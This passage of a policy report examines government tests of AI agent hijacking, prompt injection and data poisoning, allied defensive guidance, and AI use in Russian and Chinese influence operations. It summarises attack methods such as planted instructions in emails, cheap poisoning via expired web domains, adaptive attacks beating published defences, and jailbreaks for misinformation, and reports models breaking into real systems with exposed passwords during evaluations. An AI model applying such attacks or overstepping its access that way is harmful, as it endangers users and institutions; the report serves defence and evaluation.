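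The presentation was openly political. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. A government with a commercial interest in the result is not an ideal evaluator, though this doesn't make its measurements wrong. Hijacking rates also don't measure whether a developer has planted a backdoor. The centre's current mandate includes looking for backdoors and other covert behaviour in adversaries' systems, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*.

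An earlier experiment shows how much these rates depend on the attacker's effort. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, American testers worked with the UK AI Security Institute to test an agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to hijacking. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The testers then developed new attacks against the model on some of the simulated office tasks and tested them on others, where the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging environments, which they were not designed for. The model is long out of date, but the lesson about testing methods still applies. An agency that had tested the model only with known attacks would have put the risk at about a seventh of what a determined attacker could achieve.

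Repeated attempts also helped the attackers. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% after 25 attempts. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance, at least one success in 25 would have been practically certain. The lower figure implies that some attacks almost always failed on some tasks, while others needed only a few tries. CAISI found large differences between the tasks. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious program was easy and dangerous, whereas stealing a user's largest files and demanding a ransom rarely worked. Averaging the results hides these differences in success and severity. A ministry would care far more about the ransom task than about a stray harmless email, even if the ransom task succeeded less often.

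CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested another Chinese model against both fixed and tailored attacks. The testers tried 31 publicly available attacks with four malicious tasks, hidden in emails, calendar entries or documents. For each of the 12 combinations of task and hiding place, they picked the attack that had worked best in a trial run, as a real attacker might, and then tested it on new scenarios. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. An automated system then searched for attacks tailored to each model, using only one task and one hiding place. GLM-5.2 seemed to resist these attacks for longer than other models with downloadable weights, but not for as long as the closed American models.

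These findings are evidence against the idea that Chinese models are generally easy to hijack. They also make CAISI's tests harder to dismiss as propaganda, since the centre published a result favourable to a Chinese company. However, the comparison with American models is uneven because CAISI wanted to test each model as customers would normally use it. The American models had their makers' additional safeguards switched on, while GLM-5.2 ran without any. The comparison is useful to buyers but doesn't isolate how well each model resists hijacking on its own.

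Public competitions bring in more attackers than a laboratory can employ. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one that the security company Gray Swan hosted, with analysis by the American and British government institutes. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models, and at least one attempt succeeded against every model. A single success among so many attempts shows little about a model, and failure rates differed sharply between models. More capable models weren't consistently safer. Attacks that beat the more resistant models often worked on less resistant ones, but the reverse was less common, so an opponent might develop an attack on a resistant public model and then use it against a ministry's cheaper one.

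Governments also test how useful models are to attackers, and this concern competes for attention with attacks on AI systems themselves. In July 2026, the British and American institutes jointly examined the Chinese model Kimi K3, focusing on its offensive abilities (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

### Known attacks on government AI

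All these hijackings took place in simulations or competitions. Far fewer real attacks on government AI have been publicly recorded, and fewer still on military AI. Most of the real incidents that Vassilev and colleagues list involved commercial services, such as Gmail's spam filter and Microsoft's Tay chatbot. The closest to a government case is probably the attempts to fool the face checks of ID.me, whose customers include US public bodies. Those attempts look like fraud rather than the work of a hostile state.

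Official reviews tend to rely on demonstrations where records of real attacks are lacking. *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), which the UK's technology department, DSIT, commissioned from Manchester Metropolitan University and the accountants Grant Thornton, includes theoretical proofs of concept as well as real events in its collection of attacks on AI. A proof of concept shows that an attack can work, but listing it alongside real incidents makes attacks look more common than anyone has observed.

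In January 2026 the US government's CAISI asked industry for information on the security of AI agents through a notice in the Federal Register (2026), with replies due by March. In a passage that MeriTalk quotes, the centre wrote that agents "may be susceptible to hijacking, backdoor attacks, and other exploits". UK analysts try to avoid using "may" in this way because it hints at a judgement without committing to one.

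Some widely reported AI incidents don't belong in this record. Martin reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations. The models themselves were the intruders, and nobody had corrupted or deceived them. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

### Does a short record mean a low risk?

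Arguably, governments are worrying about attacks that seldom happen. Attackers generally prefer the easiest method that works, and stealing a password is easier than poisoning a training set. Researchers have known about evasion and poisoning for more than a decade, so hostile states have had time to try them. If such attacks were common, some cases should have surfaced by now.

The usual reply is that victims may not notice such attacks, and that governments would classify the ones they did notice. How much this weakens the argument depends on the share of attacks that become public. Suppose attacks occur independently, N is the number expected over some period, and a fraction d of them become public. The chance that the public hears of none is e^(−Nd), which falls below 5% once N × d exceeds 3. Hearing of no attacks would therefore be good evidence that the expected number was no more than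 about three if nine in ten became public, but it would be compatible with an expected 60 if only one in twenty did.

Nobody outside government can put a firm figure on the chance that an organisation would detect an attack on its AI systems, but there is evidence that it is low in Ireland's public sector. The *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), by Ireland's cyber agency, NCSC-IE, draws on a survey and interviews across that sector. It found that few organisations had monitoring designed for AI, and that they had trouble finding staff with the skills to manage the risks. An organisation like that might never discover that a planted instruction had altered a summary. It would have a better chance of noticing a hijacked agent that sent emails, because the messages would leave a trace. The lack of reported attacks is therefore better evidence that hijackings of this kind are rare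 than that altered summaries are.

Secrecy could explain why the public hears nothing about attacks on AI systems, but so could a lack of attacks. The NCSC had access to classified intelligence when it wrote its 2025 assessment, and it still described the exploitation of AI systems mainly as a future threat. This suggests that such attacks were not yet common, although the agency may have left out cases it wanted to keep secret.

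The record of past incidents is a poor guide to the next few years, because governments have had few AI agents to attack. In the Irish survey, adoption was at an early stage, but most organisations planned to expand their use of AI within 12 months and a significant number were considering agents. Each agent that can read and act on outsiders' messages gives a hostile intelligence service a new target.

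## What defences for AI systems do allied governments recommend, and do they hold up?

Allied cyber agencies have issued five main sets of non-binding joint guidance on securing AI systems, the first in November 2023 and the latest in May 2026. The agencies treat AI security as a branch of ordinary cyber security, so much of their advice, such as installing updates and controlling who can log in, applies to any computer network. A smaller part deals with weaknesses specific to AI. Researchers have put some of the defences against these weaknesses through tough tests, but nearly always in laboratories.

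### The guidance from 2023 to 2026

The series began with *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the UK NCSC published with its American counterpart, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to CISA (2023), 23 organisations endorsed it, including agencies from Japan, South Korea, Chile and Nigeria. The guidelines cover the design, development, deployment and operation of AI systems. Their most important advice is that suppliers should take responsibility for security, because customers usually can't see enough of an AI system to judge its risks. Suppliers should build in protection, make the safest settings the default and warn customers about any remaining risks. An intelligence agency buying a language model to summarise reports could then expect its supplier to have tested the model by attacking it before the sale, and to disclose any known weaknesses.

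*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (NSA, 2024), which the US National Security Agency wrote with six other Five Eyes agencies, is for organisations that run AI built by someone else. It is intended for owners of national security systems and defence contractors, not for a ministry that only subscribes to another company's chatbot. The agencies say these organisations should demand a threat model from the developer (an account of who might attack the system and how). Staff should also inspect an imported model in an isolated area before running it on the main network, because a model file can carry malicious code. The agencies also want two authorised people present whenever anyone handles the model's weights, since anyone who steals the weights has the whole model.

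NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which six agencies published in May 2025, covers the data that models learn from. All the Five Eyes cyber agencies except Canada's took part. Some large image collections are lists of web addresses, some of which lapse and come up for sale. In a rare estimate of an attack's cost, the agencies say an attacker could often buy enough of these addresses to poison a collection for about $1,000, and in some cases for $60.

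The strictest advice covers operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as generators, dams and water treatment works. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025), issued jointly by Five Eyes, German and Dutch agencies, says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI system, which has no standing connection back in. Operators should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control at any time, so they need to practise manual skills and learn to check the AI's output against other sensors or what they can see and hear themselves.

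In guidance issued in May 2026, NCSC-NZ and five partner agencies advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This conflicts with their observation in the same document that agents already support "mission-critical capabilities" in defence and critical infrastructure. A force that has already given an agent a critical job will find plenty of technical advice in the guidance, but it is, strictly speaking, ignoring the main recommendation. The agencies also suggest asking whether a tedious process could be simplified or dropped instead of handed to an agent. Until methods of securing and testing agents mature, they want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

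The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary, but ministers always intended it as the basis for a global standard. After a consultation, the government added a principle about the end of a system's life, when an owner retires a model or transfers it and its training data to someone else. ETSI, a European standards body, used the code and the 2023 guidelines to write a technical specification, then upgraded that to a European Standard, EN 304 223. It came out in December 2025, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes 13 principles across five stages of a system's life, and a review by national standards bodies from more than 30 countries.

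Buyers can cite a formal standard in a contract instead of negotiating a list of good practices, but the standard is not law. ETSI says it can help companies meet the cyber security provisions of the EU's AI Act, but a committee of two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is writing the standards that will underpin the Act. ETSI also promises "robust assurance across the AI supply chain" but cites no test in which compliant systems proved harder to attack.

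### Checking files and data

Cryptographic hashes recur throughout the guidance. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file of any size. Identical files give the same string, but changing one pixel in a training picture gives a completely different one. A digital signature adds evidence of who vouched for the file. The signer creates it with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

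The UK's NCSC and its partners ask developers to hash a model's files as soon as training ends. For training data, the NSA and its co-authors recommend a signed database in which staff can add entries but not alter old ones. Anyone who crops a picture or corrects a label saves the result as a new entry and signs it. An air force training a drone to recognise missile launchers, for example, would check the database's certificate before each training run and cancel the run if the check failed.

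These checks come closer to prevention than almost anything else in the guidance, because nobody knows a practical way to make an altered file match a modern hash. But a matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since the hash was made. If a contractor mislabelled some of the launcher pictures before signing them, the files would pass every later check and the drone would still learn the contractor's backdoor.

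Text from the public web is harder to verify, since pages change constantly and there is no trusted original to hash. NSA and its partners suggest accepting an item only if it appears on many separate sites, so that an attacker would have to corrupt all of them. They advise organisations that can't vet web-crawled data to avoid it. Few governments could follow that advice and still use a large language model, so the agencies also want suppliers to certify that their training data contains nothing known to be compromised. This certification would not protect against poisoned data that nobody has detected. The agencies call filtering web data "a best-effort endeavor" and decline to prescribe a method.

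One of their recommendations was to add more clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, provided those were few, so that the model "forgets" them. This now looks less effective, because Souly and colleagues found later in 2025 that the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than the amount of clean text around them. Further training on clean data can still weaken a backdoor, but a bigger training set is no protection in itself. An attacker could also overcome a filter by publishing more poisoned documents. If the filter removed 90% of them, an attacker who needed 250 to get through could publish 2,500, which is still a tiny amount of text by the standards of the web.

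The agencies also offer a rule of thumb that abrupt and dramatic changes suggest an attack, while a gradual loss of accuracy suggests ordinary drift, which occurs as the world changes and the training data becomes outdated. This rule would not reveal a backdoor until somebody triggered it.

### Limiting what a hijacked system can do

The principle of least privilege is to give each user or program only the access its task requires. It is especially useful for AI agents because ordinary software enforces the limit from outside the model, so the limit holds even when an attack on the model succeeds. Suppose a ministry's office agent can read a minister's mail and draft replies but has no permission to send them. A planted instruction could cause the model to try to forward the whole mailbox, but the mail server would block the attempt.

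NCSC-NZ and its partners say each AI agent should have its own identity, with credentials that expire when the job is done, and that the system should check permission at every request instead of once at start-up. They describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, inherits the agent's powers, then alters contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every recorded action.

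Limiting an AI system's privileges helps less when the system can do harm within its permitted task. The intelligence agency's summariser can leave a troop movement out of a summary even if it has no power to send or delete anything. An organisation can also remove only so much access before an agent stops being useful. An office agent that reads strangers' email, sees confidential files and sends messages has everything an attacker needs to steal those files. Removing any one of these abilities would block that route, but many officials would want all three.

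Human approval is meant for actions that an agent must be able to take but shouldn't take alone. The agencies want system designers, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval, and they give system resets, external network connections and the deletion of important records as examples. Approval works only if reviewers see the action itself, such as the actual recipient and text of a message, which gives them a chance of spotting a theft. If they see only the agent's description of the message, they are relying on the component that the attacker controls.

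It is unclear how often reviewers would notice a harmful request. The agencies give no figure, and they warn elsewhere in the guidance that AI agents can act faster than people can monitor them. CISA and its partners fear that staff who rely on AI will become less attentive and less skilled. A tired official who has approved 200 harmless requests in a morning may well approve a harmful one next.

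Logging helps once an attack has started. NSA and its co-authors advise recording a model's inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, and watching for rapid or repetitive queries, which may come from someone searching for an attack that works. If the logs show that a new version of the model has gone wrong, staff can restore the last good one, provided they kept a copy. Agents should not be able to write to the logs, and people should review any request to delete them. The agencies writing about agents admit that the logs are often huge and repetitive, which makes revealing entries hard to find.

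The agencies also suggest having agents check one another's work. This helps less when the agents are alike. If a planted instruction fools each of two agents 10% of the time and their failures are unrelated, it will fool both only 1% of the time. But two copies of the same model reading the same document are likely to fail together, so the instruction would fool both close to 10% of the time.

### Hardening the model

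All these measures leave the model as easy to fool as before. Adversarial training tries to change the model itself, and UK NCSC and its partners list it as an option for developers to weigh. Developers take the evasion attacker's search for the small change d that most increases the loss L, and put it inside the training process:

minimise, over the model's weights w, the average of [ the largest L(w, x + d, y) with no entry of d bigger than e ]

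At each training step, the developer attacks the current model, gives the altered pictures their correct labels and adjusts the weights to make the model classify them correctly. The next step attacks the updated model, so the altered pictures stay matched to the model as it improves. Each attack takes several calculations, each as heavy as a normal training step. With seven of these for every adjustment, training takes about eight times as much computation as normal.

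The standard benchmark uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes such as lorries, ships and birds. The attacker has full access to the model and may change each colour value by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) found that an ordinary network correctly classified 95% of clean pictures and 3.5% of attacked ones. A network given adversarial training scored 87% on clean pictures and 46% under attack. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reported improved scores of about 94% and 74%.

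Accuracy of 74% under attack is real progress, but the attacker still succeeds about one time in four. Bartoldson and colleagues projected that this accuracy would level off near 90% however much computing power developers used, partly because some altered images no longer show the original object even to a human eye. The bigger problem for an air force is that the benchmark allows only faint changes, while an enemy can make much larger ones with a tarpaulin or a printed pattern. A network trained against one kind of change often remains weak against others, so the 74% figure does not estimate how a drone would perform in the field.

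### Guarantees, and how far they reach

Adversarial training offers no guarantee, since an attack that nobody has tried may still work. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to get a guarantee for large image classifiers. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and gives the most common answer. Let s be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the probability that a noisy copy gets the leading label, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. No attacker can then change the final answer by moving the picture a distance of less than

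R = (s/2)(z(pA) − z(pB))

Here z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For example, z(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90% of the distribution lies below 1.28. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness measured from 0 to 1.

The formula comes from the attacker's best case. Moving the picture by a distance r moves all its noisy copies by r/s standard deviations. Whichever direction the attacker picks, this lowers z(pA) by at most r/s and raises z(pB) by at most r/s. The runner-up therefore cannot draw level until z(pA) − r/s = z(pB) + r/s, and solving for r gives R. With s = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

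How much protection 0.64 gives depends on the attack. In a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, changing every pixel by the same amount c gives a distance of 100c. The certificate would therefore cover changes of up to 0.0064 per pixel, which is between one and two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. If the enemy instead puts a sticker over 10 by 10 pixels of the launcher, or 1% of the picture, and it changes each of those pixels by 0.5, the distance is √(100 × 0.25) = 5, far outside the guarantee.

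More noise widens the radius but hides more of the picture. The system can only estimate pA by sampling, and Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each picture. Even if all 100,000 agreed, the radius with s = 0.5 would be only about 1.9. A radius of 5 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 1.3, more than the whole range from black to white. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, their system correctly classified 49% of test pictures with a certified radius of 0.5. Smoothing prevents a precisely defined class of attacks, but that class excludes most of what an enemy would do to a launcher.

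In 2019, the US defence research agency, DARPA, set out to find broader defences through a programme called GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception). The programme mostly produced testing tools. Its researchers built Armory, a platform for testing attacks and defences against each other under the same conditions, and expanded the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free software library that IBM had started. They also photographed printed patterns in about a thousand real scenes, so that developers could test object detectors on more realistic images than digital edits. Use of these tools has spread, and the UK NCSC and its partners recommend the toolbox to developers. Guarantees of robustness, however, remained limited to narrow classes of attack.

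For its successor, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), DARPA wants a specialist team to attack AI-equipped ground vehicles and aircraft in realistic exercises, using data poisoning, physical patterns and model theft as well as conventional hacking and electronic warfare. A battlefield attacker lacks the perfect copy of the model and the still picture that laboratory attackers often have, and the crew has other sensors. SABER could therefore show that the laboratory results exaggerate the danger, or that combined attacks succeed where single ones fail.

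### Defences against prompt injection

For language models, the guidance recommends a clear ranking of whose instructions take priority, checks on everything the model reads, and filters that look for planted instructions. NCSC-NZ and its partners claim only that input controls can "partially mitigate" the common risks. Filters also raise false alarms. Suppose a ministry receives 10,000 emails a day and one contains a planted instruction. A filter that catches 95% of such emails and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones will produce about 100 false alarms for every real attack it finds, and officials would soon be tempted to ignore its warnings.

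The more serious objection is that such defences tend to look good only until they face an adaptive attack, in which the tester knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine image-recognition defences from papers just accepted at a leading conference. Seven worked largely by disrupting the calculations that standard attacks use, and left the model itself about as fragile as before. Attacks that allowed for this defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

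The same thing has happened with language models. In October 2025, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team's adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero. CAISI's testers saw a similar gap in success rates between known hijacking attacks and new ones they designed.

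A real attacker may not get so many tries. The intelligence agency's summariser runs on a closed network, where an outsider can't see which attempts fail and adjust them. An imperfect defence will also stop careless criminals. But if a defence let through 1% of planted instructions and each attempt were independent, a persistent attacker who sent 300 emails would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not fully independent, so the true figure could be lower, but a foreign intelligence service can easily send 300 emails. It can also rehearse on a public model that resembles the target.

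A more promising approach separates untrusted text from the part of the system that chooses actions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built this way, CaMeL. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a small program, so an instruction hidden in an email never reaches the model that decides what to do. Another model, which has no tools, extracts the facts the plan needs from emails or documents. Ordinary software runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks any action that the security policy forbids.

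CaMeL completed 77% of a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with this protection, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The guarantee covers the system's actions, within the limits of a policy that somebody has to write, but not the accuracy of what it reports. A malicious email could still make the reading model give the wrong date for a meeting. The summariser gains least, because it takes no actions and its entire output depends on text that opponents may have written.

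### What prevents attacks and what limits the damage

Very few of the recommended measures fully prevent an attack. Hashes and signatures reliably expose tampering that happens after someone has signed a file. Withholding a permission prevents harms that require it, and a one-way link out of a power station prevents harms that require sending data in, so long as the software that enforces these limits is sound. Randomised smoothing rules out attacks that rely on small changes to a picture. Adversarial training, filters and instruction rankings are weaker defences. They make attacks fail more often, but they help less when the attacker studies them. Logs, backups and manual controls don't stop an attack but may limit the damage. Human approval could stop a harmful action at the last moment, but its value depends on how alert the reviewer is.

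All the other defences depend on testing before use, but the agencies have little confidence in it. NCSC-NZ and its partners write that existing test methods can give different results after minor changes in wording and only partly capture real conditions. They judge that the resulting gaps make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security.

Evidence from use is even scarcer. The agencies cite no trial in which organisations that followed the guidance suffered fewer successful attacks than those that didn't, and they don't ask readers to gather such evidence. In a worked example from CISA and its partners, a company considers AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The company would count the project a success if downtime fell by 25%, maintenance costs fell by 15% and overall equipment effectiveness rose by 10%. The security requirements cover encryption, access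 logs, network load and false alarms, but include no target for how the model should perform when someone is trying to mislead it.

For now, the safest but crudest recommendation is to keep AI agents away from important tasks. This limits the harm a hijacked agent can do, even if the other defences perform poorly. But it is hard to reconcile with the allies' plan to put new technology into their forces within 24 months, because armies buy AI agents for more than trivial tasks.

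## How do hostile states use AI in influence operations?

An influence operation is an organised campaign to shape opinion while hiding who runs it. Russia and China ran such operations long before generative AI, and the basic sequence has not changed. Somebody pays for the campaign, acquires websites and accounts, gives them believable identities, produces content and tries to get people to see it. AI has made the identities and content much cheaper to produce. It has helped less with the last step, because producing more articles does not by itself attract readers.

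*Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026), a paper for the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats in Helsinki, reports that networks linked to Russia and China have used AI tools since at least 2022. Russian operators use whatever is on the open market, because Russia can't devote much money to building its own systems. Chinese operators can also use domestic models, which help them gather data and tailor content to individual users. The paper's evidence ends in September 2025.

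### What AI changes at each stage

AI makes little difference to funding and staffing. Operators still have to buy domains and hosting, but an image generator can supply the logos and faces that make a new site look established. The Falsos Amigos network consists of about twelve apparently independent websites that republish material from CGTN, a Chinese state-controlled broadcaster. Its operators made some of the site icons with the image generator DALL-E, and the EEAS reports that several files still had the prompt in their names.

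AI saves influence operators some of the work of writing, but the saving is easy to exaggerate. RRN, a Russian network of invented media brands, published about 15 articles a week in 2025, which a small team could manage without AI. AI generated many of the articles, and people affiliated with the Moscow State Institute of International Relations wrote others. AI saves more work when operators rework existing material, for example by giving a Western outlet's story a partisan slant and posting it on a fabricated news site.

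Translation lets one message reach many countries. The operators of Falsos Amigos use AI to paraphrase and translate CGTN's reports for each site's intended audience, often at almost the same moment as the originals appear. Speed alone doesn't prove that a language model translated the text, though. Paperwall, another Chinese network, added 108 domains in its latest expansion, which targeted 40 new countries in 15 new languages. The EEAS saw signs of automation there, including poor translations with scraps of the source text left in, but no clear evidence of language models.

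Operators have also moved from generic computer voices to cloned ones, which imitate a particular person. Operation Overload, also called Matryoshka, used cloned voices in its fake videos, many of which impersonate real organisations. It produced more than 700 videos in 2025, and as many as 20 a day at its busiest. The Chinese network Spamouflage used AI to imitate a dissident's face and voice in a video where the dissident appeared to accuse the Spanish government and a campaign group, Safeguard Defenders, of corruption. Other accounts could then call for action over the invented accusation. Older methods still work. For Moldova's 2025 election, the Russia-aligned network Storm-1516 produced footage of polling stations by offline means.

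Fake personas then spread the content. Overload uses one set of accounts to post a video and another to reshare it. Spamouflage often adds a third group, which replies to government accounts with screenshots of the original post. AI can write the replies. In September 2025 TikTok disrupted more than 13,000 inauthentic accounts active around the Moldovan election. Their comments looked alike and may have been AI-generated.

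Storm-1516 increasingly pays influencers to spread its content. It is the only one of the networks that the EEAS considers capable of attracting real engagement and entering authentic public debate. This suggests that attracting an audience is harder to automate than producing content, since influencers already have an audience.

### Who runs these operations?

Analysts attribute an operation in two steps. They first group incidents that share tools, infrastructure and patterns of behaviour, and presume that a single actor is behind them. The EEAS and VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, call such a group an "information manipulation set". Analysts then try to connect the set to an organisation or a state, which takes stronger evidence. The table gives the position the EEAS took in March 2026.

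| Operation | Main method | Who is behind it | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doppelganger | Copies the websites of outlets such as *Der Spiegel* and *Le Point* | Two Russian entities, the Social Design Agency and Struktura | EU sanctions listings, which rest on intelligence and diplomatic assessments |
| Storm-1516 | Fake news sites, staged videos and paid influencers | Aligned with Russia, but not attributed | Pro-Russian content; shares targets and amplifiers with the Russian Foundation to Battle Injustice |
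| Operation Overload | Fake videos that impersonate real organisations | Aligned with Russia, but not attributed | Content that serves Russian interests; a recurring pattern of posting and resharing |
| Spamouflage | Large clusters of fake or hijacked accounts | Aligned with China | Spreads state messages and attacks dissidents |
| Falsos Amigos | Apparently independent news sites | Linked to CGTN | A state-owned company that CGTN helped to set up registered the network's root domain |

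The evidence is much stronger for some rows than for others. Anyone can check who registered a domain, but outsiders can't inspect the intelligence behind a sanctions listing. Alignment is even weaker evidence, because a sympathetic volunteer or a commercial contractor could publish the same stories.

The EEAS uses the label "not attributed", but others draw firmer conclusions. Vlahčević Lisinski (2026), in *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine*, describes Storm-1516 as linked to the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation behind a well-known Twitter operation in 2016. National governments also reach their own conclusions. China Observers' *Europe's Awakening to the FIMI Challenge* reports that Germany summoned the Russian ambassador over confirmed interference in its February 2025 federal election. The EEAS found Storm-1516 and Overload among the sources of false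 stories about Ukrainian refugees during that campaign.

The EEAS found a single network of fake accounts on X that boosted both Overload, which is aligned with Russia, and Spamouflage, which is aligned with China. The accounts seemed to work through a supplied list of posts, which suggests a business selling to several customers. Shared amplifiers can therefore mislead analysts into linking two operations that may only have used the same supplier.

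Hanhijärvi lists Communist Party departments, the Ministry of State Security, the foreign ministry, the armed forces and private companies among those involved in China's foreign propaganda and disinformation. They generally direct a wider circle of companies and influencers, but their exact roles are difficult to establish, and it is often hard to tell which institution gave the orders.

### How the EEAS counts

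In 2025 the EEAS recorded 540 incidents and about 43,000 pieces of content, or roughly 80 per incident. An incident is an action that one or more actors carry out for a specific purpose and with intent to deceive, and it may involve many posts on several platforms. In this total, a fake video that nobody watched counts the same as a campaign that reached millions.

The EEAS attributed 29% of the incidents to Russia (about 157) and 6% to China (about 32). It left the other 65% (about 351) unattributed, but says they show signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese infrastructure. Russia accounts for 83% of the attributed incidents, so China Observers is mistaken in presenting the 29% as a share of "attributable" incidents. It rightly adds that China's real share may be larger than 6% because so much of the infrastructure is covert. Russia's share could also be larger than 29% for the same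 reason.

AI-related techniques appeared in 147 incidents in 2025, compared with 41 the year before.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 505 | 540 |
| Incidents with AI-related techniques | 41 | 147 |
| Share of all incidents | 8% | 27% |
| Incidents without them | 464 | 393 |

Incidents involving AI rose by 259% while total incidents rose by only 7%, so the larger total explains very little of the increase. Incidents without AI fell by 15%. Two annual figures are not enough to support Kallas's description, in her foreword, of the growth in AI use as exponential.

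In its report, the EEAS describes its data as a "selective, time-bound sample" and doesn't claim that it represents overall activity or trends. Its analysts don't cover every region or language, and they choose which operations to follow. X accounted for 88% of instances, partly because its data is easier to access than that of other platforms.

The increase in the share of incidents that use AI could come entirely from a change in which networks analysts watch. For example, suppose one network always uses AI in 60% of its incidents and another always uses it in 5%. If the first network supplies 6% of the sample in one year, the overall AI share is 0.06 × 60% + 0.94 × 5%, or about 8%. If analysts follow it more closely the next year and it supplies 40% of the sample, the share is 0.40 × 60% + 0.60 × 5% = 27%. The share could also rise because analysts get better at recognising AI, even if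 the operators change nothing.

The 259% figure measures growth in AI cases among the incidents that one organisation chose to examine, not the growth of AI in influence operations generally. AI use probably did grow, though. The EEAS describes changes inside individual operations, such as Spamouflage's move from crudely edited pictures to AI-assisted videos, and these don't depend on how the sample was chosen.

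### Plenty of content, few readers

The EEAS found that operators using AI put quantity ahead of quality, and that ordinary viewers could easily recognise the AI-generated videos from Storm-1516 and Overload as fake. Engagement from real users stayed low. The Facebook pages connected to Falsos Amigos had thousands of followers, but their posts drew almost no response. In earlier years, Doppelganger's fake accounts had raised its view counts without producing any real discussion.

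Some of this may be because analysts identify AI by leftover prompts, error messages pasted into articles and strange voices. A well-edited article from a language model has none of these flaws and could easily be counted among the 393 incidents without AI. The count of AI incidents would then be too low, and the EEAS's sample of AI material would overrepresent the worst work. The EEAS says that videos impersonating particular people are becoming more credible, and gives the Moldovan elections as an example.

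Reports of Storm-1516's reach are hard to reconcile. The EEAS uses the network's AI videos as an example of low engagement, but says elsewhere in the same report that its content typically gets between 5,000 and 4 million views. Vlahčević Lisinski cites a much larger total from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, which found that the network's 34 false claims about France and Germany since January 2025 drew 274 million views. That is about 8 million per claim, though one claim can appear in many posts and a view isn't necessarily a person. Both findings could be true if the influencers and fake news sites brought in most of the audience and the AI videos added little. Engagement figures for the network's AI and non-AI incidents would show whether this is the case, but the EEAS doesn't give them. Even high engagement wouldn't show whether anyone changed their mind.

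### Will commercial models help?

An operator who uses someone else's model needs it to cooperate. Two groups of researchers tested this in 2026, but they measured different things.

*Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026) tested eight models for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, a NATO-accredited research centre that doesn't speak for the alliance. Each model received adversarial prompts, some plain and others disguised through code, foreign languages or jailbreaks. The share of misinformation prompts that drew output in breach of policy ranged from 5.75% for Anthropic's Claude-4-Sonnet to 80% for an "abliterated" open model, from which someone had deliberately removed the safety training. It was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 74.25% for DeepSeek-R1.

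The stripped model scored only about six percentage points higher than the released version of DeepSeek-R1 on requests for misinformation. The difference was much larger for harmful content such as weapons advice, where the scores were 74.5% and 30.5%. The comparison is rough because the two models may differ in other ways, but it suggests that the ordinary safety training of some models did little to prevent misinformation.

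Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia don't give the number of prompts, which makes small differences between models hard to interpret. They also describe a seven-day campaign about heart medication, run by AI agents, that supposedly reached more than 85,000 people and increased searches for "natural heart supplements" by 35%. They don't say whether it ran on real platforms or in a simulation, so it isn't evidence of what such agents can do to the public. The paper is also partly an argument for Western use of the same methods, since it recommends that allied institutions develop offensive tools based on models without safety constraints.

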